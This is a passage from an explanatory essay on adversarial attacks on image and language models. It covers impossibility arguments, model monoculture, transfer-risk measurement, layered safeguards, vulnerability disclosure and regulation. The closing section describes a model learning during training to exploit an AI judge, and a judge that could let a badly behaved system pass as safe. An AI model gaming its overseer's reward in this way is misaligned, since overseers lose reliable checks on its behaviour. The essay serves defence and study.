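No combination of the two avoids the problem. Consider an input whose reliable feature is $+1$ and whose weak features are $-1$. Without an attacker, it almost always belongs to the 5% of cases where the reliable feature is wrong, so the right answer is $-1$. With an attacker who reverses the weak features, it almost always comes from the 95% of cases where the reliable feature is right, so the right answer is $+1$. The classifier can't tell the two kinds of input apart, so it has to sacrifice accuracy on one or the other. Accuracy under attack is therefore at most $95/5=19$ times the ordinary error rate. A classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs can be right at most 19% of the time under attack.

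The mathematics is sound, so only the premises can be disputed. The toy model assumes that the attacker can completely reverse the weak features, and that the reliable feature is sometimes wrong when no other robust evidence is available. If the reliable feature were always right, a classifier could use it alone without losing accuracy.

Photographs may be more like that second case. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* (2020), Yang and colleagues measured the distances between pictures with different labels. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair differed by about 0.2 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attackers are usually allowed to change each value by at most 0.03, which is too little to turn one picture into the other, or to turn both into the same intermediate picture. Some function therefore labels all these pictures correctly even under attack. But training on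 a limited number of examples may not find that function, and the function may not work on new pictures.

The accuracy lost to hardening has also shrunk over time, so not all of it was inherent. In Bunzel's figures, the average hardened ImageNet model was about 25 percentage points behind the best ordinary model in 2019 and about 14 points behind in 2024. Better designs account for part of this improvement. Some trade-off may well remain, but nobody has shown how large it has to be for real photographs.

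### The argument from high-dimensional geometry

A second argument, which doesn't depend on features, is that almost every point in a space with very many dimensions lies close to the edge of any region that isn't tiny.

Suppose that inputs consist of $n$ independent values, each from a standard bell curve, and that a recogniser is wrong on a share $\mu$ of them. An old theorem about bell curves, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, gives the share of inputs that lie within distance $\varepsilon$ of an error. It is at least

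$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\varepsilon\big).$$

With an error rate of 1%, half of all inputs are within 2.3 of an error, and 99% are within 4.7. An input with 150,528 values has a typical length of 388, so changing it by less than 1% of its length is enough to cause an error for half the inputs. Better training hardly helps, because cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance for half the inputs, to 4.8. The formula is almost the same as the one for randomised smoothing because the extreme case in both is a flat boundary.

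This is an impossibility result for such inputs, because it holds for every recogniser that makes any errors, whatever its design or training. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that something like it applies to photographs, and that ImageNet may be "fundamentally susceptible" to perturbations made separately for each picture. They cite an earlier paper in which some of them proved similar results for inputs spread over a cube.

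The weak premise is again about the inputs. Independent values from a bell curve look like television static, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are alike, and photographs make up a tiny fraction of all possible pictures. If dogs and buses form two small clusters far apart, a recogniser can put its boundary in the empty space between them, and no theorem about spread-out inputs applies. Versions of the argument that allow uneven distributions include a measure of how concentrated the inputs are, and the bound becomes useless if they are too concentrated. Nobody knows how to measure this reliably for photographs, so the theorem doesn't settle whether robust image recognition is possible.

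### People as a counterexample

Human vision seems to refute both arguments. People label photographs accurately and hardly notice most of the changes that make an ordinary classifier fail. As Carlini says, any five-year-old can tell a cat from guacamole. If a brain can do this, no theorem can prove it impossible for all recognisers on real pictures.

The comparison slightly favours people, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system. The attackers in these experiments targeted networks, and people only saw the resulting pictures. Even so, when Bartoldson and colleagues' three testers labelled the pictures that had fooled the best network, their accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have labelled all the other attacked pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would be about 90%, close to where the scaling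 formula levels off. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite research in which pictures made to attack hardened networks fooled people more easily than pictures made to attack ordinary networks. Hardened networks therefore seem to share some of their remaining weaknesses with people.

Human vision is good evidence that recognisers can be much more robust than today's, since 90% is well above 75%, but not that they can be perfectly robust within these budgets. It also doesn't show how to make recognisers more robust.

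The impossibility arguments matter less for class breaks, because both let the attacker choose his change after seeing the picture. In the toy model, he lowers the weak features for one label and raises them for the other, which no fixed change can do. The geometric theorem shows that most inputs have an error nearby, but not that all the errors lie in the same direction. Neither argument rules out removing the error direction that most pictures share. Shafahi and colleagues largely did this on CIFAR-10, with a loss of less than two percentage points of accuracy.

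## Repairing the system around the model: diversity, layers and disclosure

In his essay on class breaks, Schneier advises engineers to assume that such breaks can happen and to build systems that stay secure anyway. For recognisers, this means limiting how many models one attack can reach and how much harm a wrong label can do. It also means telling the owners of affected systems about a weakness, which is harder than it is for ordinary software.

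### Monoculture in software and in models

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger, Schneier and colleagues (2003) argued for diversity at a time when nearly all personal computers ran Microsoft Windows. They compared this monoculture to a farm that grows a single crop. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because almost every computer had the same flaws. Spare computers protect a business against random breakdowns but not against a worm, which disables the spares too. Geer and colleagues therefore recommended using several kinds of system.

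An analyst quoted in *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* objected that attackers go after whatever is popular, so they would turn to the alternatives once enough people used them. Geer himself thought a world running only Linux would be just as bad. The two positions are compatible, because diversity limits how many systems fail at once without making any one system safer.

Microsoft later introduced some diversity within a single product. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), it announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code to make worms less effective. The equivalent for recognisers would be training each copy from a different random starting point. But universal perturbations still transferred between Gupta and colleagues' ten image classifiers, which differed in just this way, so owners need models that differ in more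 than their starting points.

### What three models are worth

If an attack beats each of three models with probability 0.5, the chance that it beats all three depends on how often the models fail together. The middle row assumes that the outcome is the same for all three models in 30% of attacks and that they fail independently in the rest.

| Failures | All three fail | At least two fail | At least one fails |
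|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.5% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Partly shared | 23.8% | 50% | 76.3% |
| Always together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The benefit depends on how the owner combines the models. If the system acts only when all three agree, independence cuts the attacker's chance from 50% to 12.5%. A majority vote leaves that chance at 50%, but it would help against a weaker attack. If the attacker had a 20% chance against each model, he would fool two or more of the three independent models only 10.4% of the time. But diversity helps an attacker who needs to fool only one of the three, such as a burglar willing to rob any of three banks.

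Requiring agreement also makes ordinary inputs harder to decide. If each of the three models is wrong on 5% of them, independently of the others, at least one is wrong on 14.3%, and the system needs some other way to decide those cases. The 12.5% figure applies only to an attacker who doesn't plan for all three models. An attacker who builds an attack against several surrogates at once, as in X-Transfer, is looking for the weaknesses they share.

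*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 language models made the same ordinary mistakes on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair of models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), a study of 130 models, also reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

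These figures don't measure attacks, and the comparison with random choice may exaggerate the problem. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models. Some questions are harder than others, and some wrong answers are more tempting, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than chance. For example, if 20 employers each interview a random quarter of the applicants, only 0.3% of applicants get no interview. In Kim and colleagues' simulation of hiring, where each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, and every employer would have been right to reject them.

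Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, consider monoculture less of a problem than its critics do, and warn against a quick analogy with farming. But they are writing about the fairness of decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. An attacker searches for a model's weaknesses, whereas a shared hiring program doesn't search for an applicant's, so their argument gives little reason to worry less about class breaks.

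Developers may be able to diversify their models without losing much accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. It adds that ordinary training often does not produce this variety unless developers aim for it.

### Measuring exposure with chosen surrogates

A model's owner can't measure its exposure by trying every attack from every possible surrogate. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes testing with a few surrogates instead, some similar to the model and some very different from it.

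They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment, or CKA. The owner gives the same pictures to both models and makes a table for each, recording how similar the model's internal responses are for every pair of pictures. After subtracting the averages from the tables, which gives $K$ and $L$, he computes

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

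This is again a cosine, now between two tables. Rotating a model's internal representation doesn't change the model's table, which is useful here because Gupta and colleagues proved that such a rotation doesn't stop attacks on the input from transferring.

Cox and Bunzel recommend using at least three surrogates, preferably five or more, including at least one that scores about 0.55 or more and at least one that scores about 0.35 or less. These thresholds come from convolutional image networks, most of which score between 0.32 and 0.57 when compared with each other. The owner then builds attacks on each surrogate, tries them on his own model and fits a curve to the results. For example, if attacks succeed 40% of the time from a surrogate scoring 0.57 and 10% from one scoring 0.33, a straight line predicts 25% for a surrogate scoring 0.45.

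The line is least reliable for the most dangerous attacker, one who uses the same published base model as the owner. That attacker's surrogate has a score near 1, far outside the measured range, so the owner should test this case directly. Cox and Bunzel report no experiment with their method, so nobody yet knows how well it predicts real attacks. They also concede that no practical test can cover every attack, so a low score can't certify that a model is safe.

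### Layers between the attack and the harm

An attack on a recogniser takes several steps before it does damage, and the owner can interrupt it at any of them. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) propose many such safeguards in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, and the table includes several.

| Safeguard | Step it interrupts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the model secret | Building the attack on an exact copy | Outsiders can't test the model either |
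| Limits on queries | Improving the attack by trial and error | Delays for busy legitimate users |
| Frequent updates | Using a finished attack again | Retraining and testing each new version |
| Second sensor or proof of identity | Turning a wrong label into an action | Equipment, and a rule for disagreements |
| Human review | Turning a wrong label into an action | Staff time and delay |
| Random audits | Continuing the attack unnoticed | Careful labelling of a sample |

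Secrecy helps, but it isn't enough to rely on. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with incomplete knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with complete knowledge. At 33% per attempt, an attacker who can make five independent attempts has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. Secrets also leak. Raff and colleagues describe a badly configured web service that let anyone download a facial recognition company's code and training data.

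Query limits work against attackers who need the target's answers. Fernandez and colleagues used about 6,000 queries to build each adversarial patch for their simulated billboards. A limit of 100 queries a day per account would stretch this to two months, but an attacker with 60 accounts could finish in a day. Raff and colleagues therefore suggest requiring a credit card or similar proof to open an account. They also suggest that a face recogniser should return only "match" or "no match", which would have hidden the similarity scores that Paik and Hwang's attack relied on. But a query limit doesn't stop a finished perturbation that transfers to the target, because its user needs only one try.

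Updates are meant to stop existing attacks from working. Raff and colleagues mention retraining every three months as a slow version of this. But a new model trained on the same data may well have the same weakness, as Gupta and colleagues' classifiers did. The owner should therefore test every new version against known attacks before assuming they no longer work.

A second check is most useful when it depends on something the attack doesn't affect. Raff and colleagues discuss a universal perturbation in sound, which an impostor plays while speaking so that a voice recogniser accepts him as somebody else. They suggest accepting calls only from registered phones, since the sound doesn't change the phone number. A car could compare its camera's reading of a sign with a map. If it stops when either one indicates a stop sign, a sticker on the sign no longer hides it, but a fake sign still stops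 the car. If it stops only when both indicate one, a fake sign no longer stops the car, but a sticker can make it miss a real sign. An extra sensor is less useful if the same object misleads it too, as Rampazzi's striped patterns reportedly mislead several kinds of depth sensor.

People are a good check on small perturbations, which hardly affect them, but they are slow. If a service receives a million pictures a day and a person needs five seconds for each, checking them all takes about 174 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing only the pictures that the model is unsure about requires fewer people, but it misses adversarial examples that the model misclassifies with confidence, as it often does. Human review is better suited to rare, high-stakes decisions.

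An owner can estimate how common attacks are by auditing decisions. If experts check 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no attack, the owner can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of the traffic. But a clean audit today is weak evidence about how common attacks will be in the week after somebody publishes a working one, because a class break can cause a sudden surge.

### A vulnerability without a vendor

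Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually reports it privately to the vendor. An authorised organisation gives the flaw a number in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The vendor writes a fix, and the notice lists the versions users should replace. The list gained 48,171 entries in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Owners mainly use a CVE number to find out whether a flaw affects something they run.

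In March 2020 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) applied this format to adversarial examples. Its note VU#425163 describes a vulnerability in every neural network classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps. According to the note, an attacker who can interact with such a classifier can always fool it, given enough effort. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, this took between seconds and weeks of computing on ordinary hardware.

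CERT/CC's notice on Cylance's scanner, published the year before, concerned a single company's product, whereas VU#425163 names no product. CERT/CC notified no vendors because the note describes no specific instance of the problem, and it left the severity fields blank. It knew of no specific practical solution, but it recommended adversarial training, which makes attacks harder without guaranteeing safety, and the layers of protection that any software needs. It rejected defences that only clean up the input or hide the gradient, since these fail once the attacker knows about them.

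Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, considered what would happen if such flaws received CVE numbers, assigned either to training algorithms or to individual models. One number for gradient descent would apply to almost every modern recogniser, and nobody could ever mark it as fixed. Numbering each model would fill the list with entries for the same weakness.

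NVIDIA, which publishes models itself, argues that CVE numbers are for "discrete, fixable weaknesses" and belong to the software around a model. The CVE Board's minutes record a similar finding by its working group on AI, that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models themselves. One of Raff and colleagues' cases fits this view well. Researchers evaded Proofpoint's spam filter by training a copy of it on information that the filter added to emails, then attacking the copy. That flaw has a CVE number, and the information in the emails gave Proofpoint something definite to change.

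The argument is weaker for class breaks. If someone publishes a perturbation that works on a particular image encoder, the owners of products containing that encoder need to know, even if no complete fix exists. A number that identified both the encoder and the attack would be specific enough for them to act on, for instance by adding a second check. But it would help only if companies disclosed which encoders their products contain. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) record gaps in matching flaws to products even for the existing list.

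### What NIST and the EU AI Act say

Vassilev and colleagues' 2025 catalogue for NIST, which is voluntary guidance, warns that there are no reliable benchmarks for comparing defences against adversarial examples, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*. The catalogue urges developers to test new defences against unforeseen attacks, but acknowledges that such tests are slow and difficult, which leads to less rigorous evaluations. It also calls for research to reduce the computation needed for mathematical verification.

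Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding and requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no minimum score and requires solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks, so a developer can rely partly on safeguards outside the model. It also mentions backup systems as a way to achieve robustness against faults, but Geer and colleagues' argument implies that a backup containing the same model gives no protection against a class break.

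These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

### Do most organisations need robust models?

Raff and colleagues argue that most don't. Their cost model compares an ordinary recogniser, which every attack fools, with a hardened one that is less accurate but makes no more mistakes under attack than it does otherwise. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $k$ the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake. Leaving out the cost of training, their equation implies that hardening pays if it lowers accuracy by less than

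$$z=\frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}.$$

The table shows what this means for an ordinary model with 95% accuracy. Raff and colleagues give the example in the first row, and the other rows follow from the same equation.

| Share of attacks | Relative cost of an attack | Accuracy a hardened model needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 94.05% |
| 1% | 10 | 86.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 47.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 94.1% |
| 50% | 1 | 47.5% |

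On ImageNet, hardened models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. If 1% of inputs are attacks, that loss is worthwhile only if an attack does about ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. This calculation makes hardening look better than it is, because it ignores the extra mistakes that real hardened models make under attack. Hardening also takes more computing. Raff and colleagues estimate that training takes 100 to over 1,000 times as much, while Bartoldson and colleagues' training steps took about nine times as much as usual but needed far more images.

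The equation also assumes that attacks arrive at a steady average rate. A company with the same average could go bankrupt if it faced no attacks for years and then a great many in one week. Each customer of a shared model also counts only its own losses, so every customer may reasonably decide against hardening even though together they would gain from it. Raff and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending robust models for companies whose models many others build on, as well as for governments, banks and other especially valuable targets.

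Raff and colleagues tested their argument on eight well-known cases, most of them from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. Only one involved criminals who made money by fooling a recogniser. Fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a government office's face check, then submitted false invoices worth $77 million. Their remedy would have been to register people in person and give them a cryptographic key, which would have made the face check much less important. This example supports their case for safeguards outside the model.

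Raff and colleagues accept that Cylance's scanner is the exception, where robust machine learning was one of the few workable remedies because anyone could buy the product and study it at home. It was also the clearest class break on their list, so their general conclusion may hold for most organisations but be wrong for the products that a class break would harm most. The small number of recorded crimes is reassuring but inconclusive, since successful attackers have no reason to report themselves. Nobody is known to have exploited KataGo's weakness in the three years before researchers found it.

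### When one AI system checks another

Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, worry about a different use, in which a second model, the helper, scores or inspects the main one. Many plans for keeping advanced AI systems safe depend on such a helper. If its score is also the main system's reward, training will favour any behaviour that the helper wrongly scores highly, whether or not anyone intends it. They consider a vulnerable helper more dangerous than a vulnerable main system, because it could let a badly behaved system pass as safe.

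A model can learn such an exploit during training without any outside attacker, as happened with the AI judge that rewarded empty answers. The researchers noticed because the answers became absurdly short, but an exploit that produced convincing answers would be much harder to detect.

Kim and colleagues found a milder problem that occurs without any attack or training. Judge models overrated models that were less accurate than they were, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company.

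Raff and colleagues' equation helps explain why the two groups reach different conclusions. A typical company may see one attack in thousands of inputs. In training, the model can discover through any answer what the judge will wrongly reward, and once it finds something that works, $p$ can become very large. The last row of the table, where half of all inputs are attacks, is closer to the training case, and there even a large loss of accuracy would be worth accepting. The groups therefore disagree more about which systems matter most than about how well defences work.

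In 2023 Gleave and colleagues personally estimated a 20% chance that somebody would solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. They compare the hopeful case with cryptography, where attackers broke new ciphers for decades until designers produced some that have so far resisted attack.

But they don't think safety has to wait for robust models. They propose periodically returning the main system to an earlier saved version and continuing its training with the improved helper. The helper then only has to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same attack. They also recommend keeping the main system from querying any helper that training doesn't require. Finally, they recommend using several helpers that work in different ways, such as one that attacks the main system and one that examines its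 internal workings. These helpers have to be substantially different, because AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. For a programming task, running the finished program would probably add more to one judge's verdict than asking several more judges.
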